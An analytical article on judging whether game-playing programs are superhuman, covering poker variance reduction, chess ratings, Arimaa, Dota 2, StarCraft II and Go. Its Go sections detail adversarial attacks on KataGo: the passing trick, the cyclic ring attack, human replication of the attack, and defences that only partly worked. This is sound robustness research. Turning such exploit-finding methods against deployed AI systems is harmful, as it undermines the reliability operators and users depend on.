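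AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, corrects for more of this luck. Burch and colleagues designed it for matches in which they know one player's complete strategy, as they do when a program plays a human. It also needs a rough estimate of how much each situation is worth, fixed independently of the results. The simplest part of the method deals with chance events such as the turn of a card:

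correction = average estimated value before the card - estimated value after the card.

In an invented game, a program is equally likely to receive a good or a bad card. The good card has an estimated value of +8 and the bad card -6, for an average of +1. The correction is 1 - 8 = -7 after a good card and 1 + 6 = +7 after a bad card. The four outcomes below are equally likely.

| Card | Actual result | Correction | Corrected result |
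|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +14 | -7 | +7 |
| Good | +6 | -7 | -1 |
| Bad | -4 | +7 | +3 |
| Bad | -12 | +7 | -5 |

Both columns of results average +1, but the variance falls from 97 to 20, so about a fifth as many hands would give the same precision. The estimates in this example are wrong, since the good card is really worth +10 on average and the bad card -8. These errors don't bias the average, because the probabilities of the cards are known and the corrections therefore average zero. Better estimates would reduce the variance further.

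AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices. Suppose the program bets three times out of four in some situation and checks otherwise, and the estimated values are +4 for betting and 0 for checking. The average before the choice is +3, so the correction is -1 after a bet and +3 after a check. Weighted by how often each choice happens, these corrections also average to zero.

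In its last step, AIVAT averages the result over all the cards the program might have held, weighted by how likely the program was to hold them and act as it did. This works because the human cannot see the program's cards, and so would have made the same decisions if the program had held different cards and acted the same way. Suppose cards with 60% of the weight would have won 20 big blinds and cards with the other 40% would have lost 20. AIVAT credits the program with +4 big blinds, whichever cards it actually held. This requires the program's action probabilities for every hand it could have held, but no knowledge of the human's strategy.

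In the simulated no-limit games, these steps together cut the standard deviation by 68%, from 13 big blinds to about 4, which reduces the number of hands needed for the same precision by a factor of ten. In a second test, a weak program played a million hands against a stronger one. Its estimated loss per hand was 50 thousandths of a big blind, give or take 26, from counting chips, and 55, give or take 8, using AIVAT. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports an even larger reduction for DeepStack, another poker program, which had better estimates of the value of its positions.

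If Claudico's hands had allowed the same reduction, the interval around its loss would have shrunk from 9 big blinds per 100 hands to less than 3. A loss of 9 would then have been conclusive, although the correction could also have changed the estimated loss.

### Libratus and its overnight repairs

In 2017, Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four professionals, two of whom had also played Claudico. The match lasted 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Libratus won by about 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

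With the standard deviation from the simulations, the rough 95% interval is 74 to 220 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The lower limit is well above zero, so luck is a poor explanation for the win even without AIVAT. Libratus played 1.5 times as many hands as Claudico, which narrowed the interval by less than a fifth, so its result was more conclusive mainly because its margin was larger.

Libratus changed during the match, however. Its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, had computed its basic strategy for a simplified game with a limited choice of bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount early in a hand, Libratus treated it as a nearby size in its strategy. The professionals looked for amounts that this approximation handled badly. Each night the program took some of the amounts they had bet most often that were also furthest from the sizes in its strategy, computed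 responses to them, and added those responses to the strategy. These additions corrected weaknesses in Libratus's own play and did not target the professionals' mistakes.

The winning margin is therefore an average over a series of programs, each harder to attack than the one before. It is good evidence that Libratus, with its nightly repairs, was stronger than these four players, but weaker evidence about a frozen Libratus, because the professionals kept losing access to weaknesses they had found. Duplicate dealing and AIVAT remove luck from the hands people played, but they do not show what would have happened if the program had stayed the same.

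### Judging chess players by their moves

Chess has no dice or cards to correct for, but using only the result also discards most of the evidence, because each game contains dozens of decisions. Regan uses these decisions to calculate what he calls an intrinsic performance rating. The chess engine Rybka 3, a former computer champion, scores essentially every legal move in each position. A statistical model trained on thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700 relates the quality of a player's choices to a rating. The calculation skips the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.

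The table gives Regan's ratings for the main chess matches, with error bars of two standard deviations. The last two columns compare the machine's lead estimated from the moves with its lead estimated from the score. The error bars on the lead are calculated as if the two players' ratings were independent.

| Match | Machine's moves | Human's moves | Lead from moves | Lead from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
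| Deep Blue and Kasparov, 1996 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 | +305 ± 309 | -120 |
| Deep Blue and Kasparov, 1997 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 | +265 ± 322 | +58 |
| Deep Fritz and Kramnik, 2002 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 | +170 ± 209 | 0 |
| Deep Junior and Kasparov, 2003 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 | +105 ± 411 | 0 |
| X3D Fritz and Kasparov, 2003 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 | +480 ± 432 | 0 |
| Hydra and Adams, 2005 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 | +335 ± 209 | +417 |
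| Deep Fritz and Kramnik, 2006 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 | +245 ± 310 | +120 |

Deep Blue's 1997 rating, estimated from its moves, is 2850, close to the 2878 implied by the score. But the moves give no more precise an estimate of its lead over Kasparov than the score did, even with 205 from each side, because a few large errors can dominate a sample of that size. The method helps more with one-sided matches. Hydra's score against Adams was consistent with a lead of anywhere from 15 to over 1,000 points, while the range estimated from the moves is roughly 130 to 540.

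Estimates based on the moves put the machine ahead in all seven matches, including the one that Deep Blue lost. In the five matches up to 2003, the machines scored 14.5 out of 30, which puts them 12 rating points behind, give or take about 88. The average of the move-based estimates, weighted by precision, puts them 236 points ahead, give or take 136. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 250 points between the two estimates.

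One explanation is that a chess program, Rybka 3, evaluated the moves. Regan warns that the ratings really measure similarity to Rybka 3, and older engines may have shared some of its preferences and errors. When an older engine misjudges a position in the same way as Rybka, it gets credit for a mistake. Intrinsic ratings use an engine's evaluations to define good moves, so any bias in those evaluations carries over to the ratings. AIVAT is less vulnerable to this problem because its corrections average zero even if its estimates are poor.

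The ratings also reflect a player's accuracy more than how difficult they make the game for the opponent. Kasparov's moves against X3D Fritz earned him only 2475, yet he drew the match and won one game by keeping the position closed. A move that Rybka 3 evaluates as slightly inferior may be the best practical choice against an opponent that will misplay the resulting positions. The method lowers a player's rating for such moves, which is a particular problem in matches where the human relied on anti-computer play.

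Weak opponents can have the reverse effect and make accurate play easy. HITECH, an earlier chess machine by Berliner, earned a rating of 3085 ± 275 for its moves in four games against the grandmaster Arnold Denker in 1989, but only 2445 ± 325 at that year's world computer championship. Denker's own moves rated 2100. HITECH's strength did not change by 640 points within a year, so the higher rating probably owes a lot to the positions Denker allowed it to reach.

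### Fog of War chess

The simplest remedy for a short match is to play more games, which is easier when the games are fast. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, tested their Fog of War program Obscuro against the player ranked first on Chess.com's blitz list for the variant in August 2024. The match consisted of 20 games, ten on each of two days, with three minutes per side per game plus two seconds per move.

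Obscuro won 16-4. Two equal players would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, 1.2% of the time. The score implies a lead of 241 Elo, the same as AlphaGo's 4-1 win over Lee, but with four times as many games, the exact interval of +44 to +486 is entirely above zero. In 100 other games, against players rated between 1450 and 2006, Obscuro won 97 and lost 3.

Zhang and Sandholm conclude that Obscuro is superhuman. The 20 games support this for fast play against the leading specialist if the results were close to independent. If the correlation between any two games were 0.1, the 20 games would provide as much information as seven independent ones, and the probability that equal players would produce such a score would rise to about 11%. The human had one night to analyse the first ten games and look for weaknesses, which is little time to learn how an unfamiliar program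 plays.

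## Arimaa, Dota 2 and StarCraft II: what changes when humans can practise against the program

Methods like AIVAT and duplicate dealing reduce the effect of luck on a result, but they cannot correct for a human who gets better at beating the program as the games go on. *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports an example from competitive Pokémon, a video game in which two players battle with teams of creatures. Its best program won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Testers said that the program was very strong at first but played worse in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough consecutive games. A second program, trained only to beat the first, eventually won nearly every game against it.

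### A human who learns during the match

Suppose a champion has a 10% chance of winning the first game against an unfamiliar program. Each game raises that chance by 10 percentage points until it reaches 60% in game 6, and it stays there. The program never changes, and there are no draws.

| Games counted | Program's expected score per game | Implied lead of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.90 | +382 |
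| Games 1 to 5 | 0.70 | +147 |
| Games 1 to 10 | 0.55 | +35 |
| Games 1 to 20 | 0.475 | -17 |
| Game 6 onwards | 0.40 | -70 |

The program would win a five-game match 85% of the time, even though the champion becomes the favourite in game 6. If the champion first played five practice games against the same program, the program would win the match only 32% of the time.

This error shrinks slowly as the match gets longer. While still learning, the champion scores a total of 1.5 points less than a fully prepared champion would, so after n games (n ≥ 5) the program's average score is too high by 1.5/n. That is 0.15 after ten games and 0.02 after 75. The usual 95% interval does not account for this error because it assumes a fixed expected score.

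The numbers in this example are invented, and a real champion might learn more slowly or find nothing to learn. Programmers can also improve the program between games, as IBM's did against Kasparov, which moves the score in the program's favour. To find out how long a program's advantage lasts, organisers have to freeze the program and give people time to practise against it.

### The rules of the Arimaa Challenge

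The Arimaa Challenge came closer to this than most contests. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, published Arimaa in 2002. He designed it after Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue because he wanted a game that people could play with a chess set but that computers would find difficult. Each side has 16 pieces, from a single elephant down to eight rabbits, and takes up to four one-square steps per turn. Stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones, and a player usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. David Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* puts the average at about 17,000 legal moves per turn. Pieces move slowly and captures are harder to force than in chess, so good play depends heavily on long-term judgement.

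In the yearly Arimaa Challenge, the best program played humans for a prize of at least $10,000. Arimaa's *Omar Syed vs bot_Bomb* gives the rules for the first Challenge, in 2004. The program ran on an ordinary computer costing no more than $1,000. Its developers could not change it from the start of the playoffs between programs until the end of the Challenge, although it could adjust itself. To qualify, it had to play at least 20 rated games online, including six against at least three humans. It had to use its full thinking time in these games, which made it harder to hide its strength. The human defender could study its past games. After the Challenge, the organisers put the programs from the playoffs online for anyone to play, so the next year's defenders could practise against them.

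Syed defended the prize himself in 2004 and won 8-0. From 2006, a program had to win at least two games out of three against each of three defenders, so that the result no longer depended on one person's form or style. A program exactly as strong as each of them would do this one time in eight. To have an even chance, it would need to be about 154 Elo stronger than each of them. By itself, this rule was more likely to make the crossing date too late than too early.

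The organisers of the Arimaa Challenge repeated the test every year until a program won, which gave weaker programs several chances to get lucky. A program 100 Elo points weaker than each human defender would have a 2.6% chance of winning the prize in a single year, but about a 12% chance over five years.

### Eleven years of human wins

Humans won every Challenge from 2004 to 2014, by scores ranging from 6-3 to 9-0. The annual results on the Arimaa website add up to 82 human wins and 15 losses, which puts the programs 295 Elo behind on average. In four of those losses, the human had started without a piece as a handicap. Wu (2011), in *Move Ranking and Evaluation in the Game of Arimaa*, used ratings from the Arimaa server to put the top programs about 300 points behind the best players.

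Both programs and humans improved during these years. David Fotland's program Bomb played in the first five Challenges. He said in a press release on Emediawire that for a while it had been "as strong as or stronger than any person". Human players then improved rapidly and developed strategic ideas that he found very difficult to program. A match at the right moment in Arimaa's early years could therefore have given a date for programs overtaking humans, even though humans later regained the lead. Chess and Go players had centuries of theory before they met a strong program, so they had less room to improve that quickly, though they still had to learn how the program played.

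Some of what Arimaa players learned was specific to computers. When they were losing, they sometimes gave up several pieces to start a fight close to the goal. The program took the pieces, even though only the fight mattered, and lost. Wu called these wins swindles, and he changed the evaluation function of his own program, Sharp, to allow for the chance that such a fight would decide the game.

The change gained Sharp only about 15 Elo in games against other versions of itself. It was probably worth more against humans who knew the trick, because the other versions were not looking for chances to use it.

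### Sharp's 7-2 win

Wu, who later wrote the Go program KataGo, won the Challenge with the program Sharp in April 2015. Sharp had already won 18 games in a row against other programs. The year's two best programs then played screening games against humans, and Sharp won 28 of its 30. In the Challenge, it beat the top-ranked player, Mathew Brown, 2-1, the fourth-ranked Jean Daligault 2-1, and the thirteenth-ranked Lev Ruchka 3-0.

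A 7-2 score implies a lead of 218 Elo over the average defender, with an exact 95% interval of -71 to +615. A program equal to the defenders would win at least seven of nine games 9% of the time. Sharp scored 4-2 against Brown and Daligault alone, and an equal program would do at least that well 34% of the time.

Results from the earlier Challenges help narrow the estimate. In 2014 humans beat the program Ziltoid 7-2, which puts it 218 points behind them. Sharp was about level with its closest rivals that year, and its rating on the Arimaa server then rose by 315 points at the slower time limit. If Sharp started level with Ziltoid, a reasonable forecast before the 2015 match would have put it 97 points ahead of the defenders, with a standard deviation of about 170. Combining that forecast with Sharp's 7-2 win in 2015 gives a lead of about 170 points, with a standard deviation of about 110,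 and a 94% chance that Sharp was the stronger side. These figures somewhat overstate Sharp's advantage, because the 2014 defenders ranked lower than those of 2015.

This match had a more useful series of earlier results behind it than any other match between humans and a program discussed so far. The rules also removed several doubts that remained after Deep Blue's win. Sharp had no special hardware, Wu could not repair it between games, and it had to beat three people with different styles. It had also played humans in public before the match.

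Practice was still a problem because Sharp had improved so quickly that anyone who had prepared against the programs of 2014 had faced much weaker opponents. The order of the results also suggests that the defenders may have been learning during the match. Sharp won the first six games, two against each defender, and then lost its third games against Brown and Daligault. If nothing had changed during the match, there would have been only an 8% chance of both losses falling in the last three games. But Sharp had already secured the prize by then, so the defenders may have played better because they were under less pressure.

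Wu thought Sharp had probably needed some luck. He described it as at least close to the level of the top players, but wrote that there was "still a small way to go" before a program was clearly dominant. That summer Sharp, with some human assistance, began an exhibition game against a team that included many top players, with a week for each move. Wu thought the team was likely the favourite. If he was right, any advantage Sharp had depended on the time limit as well as on how well its opponents knew it.

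### OpenAI's one-on-one bot

Professionals had less chance to prepare for the video game exhibitions, but OpenAI, an American AI company, twice let the public play its Dota 2 programs afterwards. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI began with a one-on-one version, and in August 2017 its bot beat several professionals around the time of The International, the game's world championship.

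One of them, Sumail, called the bot "unbeatable". OpenAI then set it up at an event at The International, where players tried to beat it by any means over more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* sorts the exploits that worked into three types. One was creep pulling. Each side has a steady supply of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, which normally march towards the enemy base. A player could attract the bot's creeps just as they appeared, and repeat this with each new group until dozens were chasing the player. The bot responded poorly because this was so different from anything it had encountered in training.

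The professional Pajkatt beat one version with a less eccentric plan. He lured the bot into a fight and then used items that restored his health. The bot usually judged very well who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who bought one of those items, a magic wand, so early in the game.

If OpenAI had stopped after the games against Sumail, the bot would have appeared to have no practical weakness. The public games revealed one, but Sumail's losses are still just as informative about how the bot performed against normal expert play.

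### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played the team version, with copies of one neural network controlling the five heroes. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) recounts that players objected to how much OpenAI had simplified the game. The company removed most of the restrictions before Five played at The International in August 2018, where it lost.

On 13 April 2019 Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2-0 in a best-of-three. If the teams were equal, Five would win 2-0 one time in four, and the exact interval for its lead starts at -290 Elo. The match still used only 17 of the 117 heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that Five was moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match, so nobody outside OpenAI could have practised against the final program for more than about a week.

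When OpenAI announced the public games that followed, it acknowledged that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot and said it did not know how far this was true of Five. From 18 to 21 April anyone could enter a team. Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%, against 3,193 teams. Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win for Five if the humans abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times. Most of those teams were probably losing when they quit. Without the abandoned games, Five's record was 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

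These totals are less informative about learning than they look. The average team played Five only 2.3 times. According to GamesBeat, players spent an average of two and a half hours against it, although one spent nearly 30. Most games were therefore early encounters with an unfamiliar program, as in an exhibition match. Most opponents were also far weaker than OG. An exploit that few people knew would barely change the overall percentage. If ten teams had found a method that always worked and each had used it four times, Five would still have won 99.4% of its games.

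Looking at who won the 42 games is more useful. Berner and colleagues report that 29 teams won at least one, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) attributes ten of the wins to a single team. Engadget adds that three other teams each won three in a row, but the totals allow for only two. The other 28 teams shared 32 wins, and giving each team one leaves four, enough to bring two teams up to three. The two sources may have counted teams differently when line-ups changed.

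Either way, the wins were very unevenly spread. If every team had the same 0.6% chance in every game, the probability of a team winning both of two given games would be about 1 in 30,000. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that OpenAI had switched off Five's learning, which let teams repeat whatever had worked. It reports that the two teams with the longest streaks seemed to have worked out the best strategy.

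Skill could also explain the streaks. GamesBeat reports that 115 players beat Five and that most of them held Immortal rank, the highest in the game. A very strong team might have won regularly from its first game, without learning anything specific about Five. Losing five games and then winning ten would be much better evidence of learning than winning ten of fifteen in a mixed order, but we can't tell which happened from the total of ten wins. The streak does make it implausible that Five had a 99.4% chance of winning against every team.

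### AlphaStar and the live game

In StarCraft II, players build bases and command armies in real time, and see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. DeepMind presented its program AlphaStar in January 2019 with recordings of two five-game matches from the previous month. AlphaStar had won both 5-0, against the professionals TLO and MaNa.

AlphaStar's 10-0 score gives a lower limit of +140 Elo if we treat the results as ten independent games against one program. But DeepMind had trained a league of agents against each other and used several of them in the ten games. If MaNa noticed in game 1 that his opponent defended badly against a certain attack, the next agent might not have the same weakness. In terms of the learning example, he could be back at 10% in every game.

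DeepMind could reasonably reply that switching agents is as legitimate as randomising decisions in poker, and that a mixture of strategies can be harder to exploit than any one of them. On that view, the 10-0 score applies to the mixture, which players could exploit only through weaknesses that its agents shared. The score is much weaker evidence about any single agent that a player could study for a month.

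The agents also received information about everything visible to their side at once, while TLO and MaNa had to move a camera and could look closely at only one area at a time. Practice would not necessarily shrink this advantage, since a human who understood an agent perfectly would still have to move the camera.

In a live game during the broadcast, MaNa beat a new agent that, like him, had to use a camera. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of the agent's base in a transport. Each time, the agent pulled its army back to deal with them, then sent it out again when the transport left. Meanwhile, MaNa built up an army strong enough to win.

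If MaNa's chance of winning had been the same in all six games, his only win would have had a one-in-six chance of coming last, so the order alone is weak evidence that he had learned. The camera and the change of agent could also explain the different result. His method is more informative than the score, because the same distraction worked several times within one game and the agent did not counter it. A second game against that agent would have tested whether MaNa could do it again, but the exhibition ended after the first.

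## Amateur wins against superhuman Go programs

Researchers have played thousands of repeat games against Go programs, a chance MaNa never had against AlphaStar. In 2022 they trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. An amateur player then studied the new program's games, learned its method and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

### How strong the programs were

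*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimated KataGo's strength indirectly, starting from ELF OpenGo. That open-source program, modelled on AlphaZero, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. The exact lower confidence limit for its expected score is 0.83, which corresponds to a lead of 277 Elo over its average opponent.

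They then assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of games against the world's top player, who was rated 3845. They used games between programs to compare ELF OpenGo with KataGo and to measure how KataGo's strength grew with the number of positions it examined before each move, called visits.

| KataGo's search | Estimated rating | Comparison with humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2738 | Weak professional |
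| 8 visits | 3063 | Top 500 |
| 512 visits | 4500 | Over 600 points above the top player |

By this estimate, KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. Wang and colleagues concede that the 20 games do not guarantee the 90% assumption. If ELF OpenGo led its four opponents by only 277 points, and those opponents were on average 200 points weaker than the top player, KataGo's ratings would fall by about 320 points. With 512 visits, it would still be more than 300 points ahead of every human.

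Games between related programs can exaggerate rating gaps, as they may have done for AlphaGo. Much of that error should cancel here, because the calculation subtracts 1,657 points to get from ELF OpenGo to KataGo without search, then adds 1,762 to get to KataGo with 512 visits. The evidence that KataGo was superhuman against ordinary opponents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AlphaGo was in 2016.

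### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a new network in a similar way, but its opponent was always a frozen copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. They could give KataGo's network any position and see which moves it favoured, but they did not use its internal values.

When a Go program looks ahead, it normally assumes that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The attacker instead used its access to KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that would work against KataGo even though a sensible reply would defeat them.

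An untrained network would lose nearly every game to KataGo at full strength, so the attacker's training began against an early, weak version. Once the attacker was winning often enough, the researchers moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more visits per move, eventually up to 131,072, while the attacker kept to 600. The attacker's training took about a million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

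### The passing trick

The first trained attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones in KataGo's area. It then passed, and KataGo passed too, which ended the game in a loss for KataGo.

Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. But the games used computer scoring rules, which remove only stones that cannot possibly survive and count an empty region for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The scattered stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while the attacker's corner counted in full.

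Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness. They reply that KataGo does not take human customs into account and was safe under human rules only by luck. Wang and colleagues add that they had set KataGo to play by the computer rules, which were also among the most common in its training, so it was making a real mistake. Just before passing, it predicted that it would win by an average of 135 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

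The trick is still weak evidence about matches against people. It stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits, well below the superhuman range. The researchers also blocked it with a simple rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games in a new test. The rule lowered KataGo's rating in normal play by only about 30 Elo.

### The cyclic attack

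Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

The second attacker first placed a small group that looked dead and let KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the attacker surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo had simple ways to save its stones, such as capturing the small group in the middle. Wang and colleagues think that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found them. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

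David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone around a ring-shaped group without detecting when it has completed the loop. It would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the group as safe. In one experiment, changing the colour of a single stone to break the ring barely affected the real state of the game but dramatically changed KataGo's evaluation. This suggests that the ring shape causes the error, but it does not show that double counting is the reason.

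| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected from the passing trick | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | +540 |
| Unprotected | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | +623 |
| Unprotected | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | +263 |
| Unprotected | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | +164 |

The last result comes from only 50 games, but its exact interval, about +50 to +285 Elo, is still entirely above zero. At ten million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search clearly helped KataGo but did not eliminate the weakness. The researchers took five positions that KataGo could still have won, from games it went on to lose, and gave it a billion visits in each, but it chose a losing move every time.

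### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied the attacker's games until he could carry out the attack himself. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* places him one level below the top amateur rank and quotes him saying the method is "not super-difficult" to learn.

News reports said that Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games, and the research team's own record, *Human games*, confirms the score. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* named his opponent only as KataGo, but RobertJasiek pointed out on a Go forum, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that the original newspaper story had been less clear. The opponent was JBXKata005, a 9-dan bot running a customised KataGo on the online server KGS. It was the strongest bot available there and had no connection with the researchers. *Human games* does not give its number of visits. In the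 game Pelrine lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

He also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, another open-source program, at 4,096 visits. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and he beat JBXKata005 even after giving it nine handicap stones.

| Match | Score | Chance of doing as well if equal | Elo difference | Exact 95% interval |
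|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and Lee Sedol | 4-1 | 19% | +241 | -161 to +918 |
| Pelrine and JBXKata005 | 14-1 | 0.05% | +458 | +131 to +1109 |
| Pelrine and Leela Zero | 6-3 | 25% | +120 | -148 to +437 |

Pelrine's 14-1 result is far stronger evidence against the players being equally strong than AlphaGo's 4-1. A player equal to the opponent would do at least as well as Pelrine in only about one of every 2,000 such matches.

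His 6-3 score against Leela Zero is stronger evidence than it looks by the same test, because nobody had expected an equal match. Gleave and colleagues think that even the best humans would struggle to win 1% of games against such programs. A player with a 1% chance in each game would win six or more games in fewer than one in ten billion nine-game series. Luck cannot explain the result, though the score doesn't settle which side would win a longer series.

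Pelrine had also finished learning before these games began, so his score measures how well a prepared opponent does against an unchanging bot.

### Beating KataGo without being better at Go

The trained attacker is a very weak Go player. After a month and more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, its rank was about 17 kyu, which is novice level. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker was at some disadvantage against humans because it predicted their replies with KataGo's network. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attacker also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

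The Elo formula would give the attacker a rating above 5,000 based on its 95.7% score against KataGo at 4,096 visits. But KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker, so no single rating scale can predict all three results. Wang and colleagues' own estimate of KataGo's strength assumes such a scale. That assumption may work well among players who are all trying to play good Go, but it fails for an opponent trained to exploit one program.

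Pelrine is a much better player than the attacker, but his 14-1 score does not mean he is stronger than KataGo either. The clearest sign of this is that he won a game even after giving the bot nine stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional who received nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine won only because the bot misjudged one kind of position so badly, and a professional who learned his exploit could presumably use it at least as well.

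The exploit was not limited to KataGo. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Other Go players have used the method by hand against Sai and Fine Art, two other strong programs.

### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began defending KataGo by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in the attacker's games. By May 2023, the original attacker won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when it searched. But after more training against the improved networks, the attacker won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

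Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's continuing defence and two others. In one, they trained an attacker and a defended KataGo in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender met a new version of the attack each time. In the other, they built a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings.

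They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's practice positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Wu's practice positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The 56% result matters most because it came against the strongest of these programs, using a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the May 2024 KataGo was already superhuman at 64 visits, and here it had a thousand times as many. Training the attacker took only 9% as much computing power as training KataGo. But 56% corresponds to a lead of just 42 Elo, and the original attacker had scored 72% against a KataGo with far more visits. The defence had probably made KataGo harder to beat, though different attackers' win rates don't measure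 progress precisely.

The transformer result is weaker evidence about how much compute it takes to attack a top program. The new program had received little training, and its attacker was trained with more than four times as much compute in total. The program was also only about as strong as the best humans, winning two of three games against professionals. It still lost to the same kind of ring, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause of the weakness.

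An attacker trained against the final program from the nine rounds won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. A different attacker won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits. Someone who had tried only the first attacker could easily have concluded, wrongly, that search made the program safe.

One new attacker, which did not use a ring, won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 KataGo by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and a group it had treated as dead survived.

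Pelrine tried the new attacks by hand against the December 2023 version. He needed more than 20 attempts to win a game at 512 visits with one kind of ring, but only three to win at 4,096 visits with a larger ring. The two-stone trick worked for him only when KataGo did not search. These were experiments and not a match, but they suggest that an amateur could no longer expect to win 14 games out of 15.

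KataGo has continued to change since then. KataGo's *Releases* (2026) lists a 25 May update that mostly fixed software bugs. The project also released its own transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, which uses KataGo to analyse players' games, reports that these networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often.

Even if the new networks misread fewer positions in ordinary games, an opponent trained to find such positions might still beat them. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect transformers alone to remove the weakness. They also mention a 2024 study of a network that combined transformer and conventional designs, which handled ring positions better than a conventional network but still got some wrong. Measuring how much of the weakness remains in the 2026 networks would require a new attack on them.

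### What "superhuman" should mean

Some people concluded that programs with such a weakness should not count as superhuman, as in the 2023 LessWrong post "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs". The argument has some force because players may make any legal move, and finding an opponent's weaknesses is part of the game. A human champion who lost 14 of 15 games to an amateur would have trouble claiming to be the best player in the world. A human would also probably stop falling for the trick after a game or two, which a program cannot do unless it is updated.

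However, requiring a program to have no exploitable weakness would be too strict. Nobody plays Go perfectly, so a frozen copy of any champion would presumably lose to an opponent that could practise against it a million times, a test that humans never face.

Tseng and colleagues propose a more reasonable standard. They call a program human-robust if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not. In their more formal version, an all-knowing observer picks moments at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if that person would consistently do much better, even without hindsight. KataGo fails easily because an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring.

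Taken literally, the formal version would also apply to some human champions. In 2006, Kramnik missed a mate in one against Deep Fritz that an ordinary club player would have seen. But nobody knew how to make Kramnik miss it again, while Pelrine could lead a program into the same mistake game after game. A fair standard should therefore concern blunders that an opponent can cause repeatedly.

On the other reading, "superhuman" describes average strength against normal opponents, which is also what ratings measure. Gleave and colleagues use the word this way when they say that a program can usually surpass top professionals but do worse than an amateur in certain situations. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses in the three years before their work, so its normal opponents in that time did not include anyone who could beat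 it this way.

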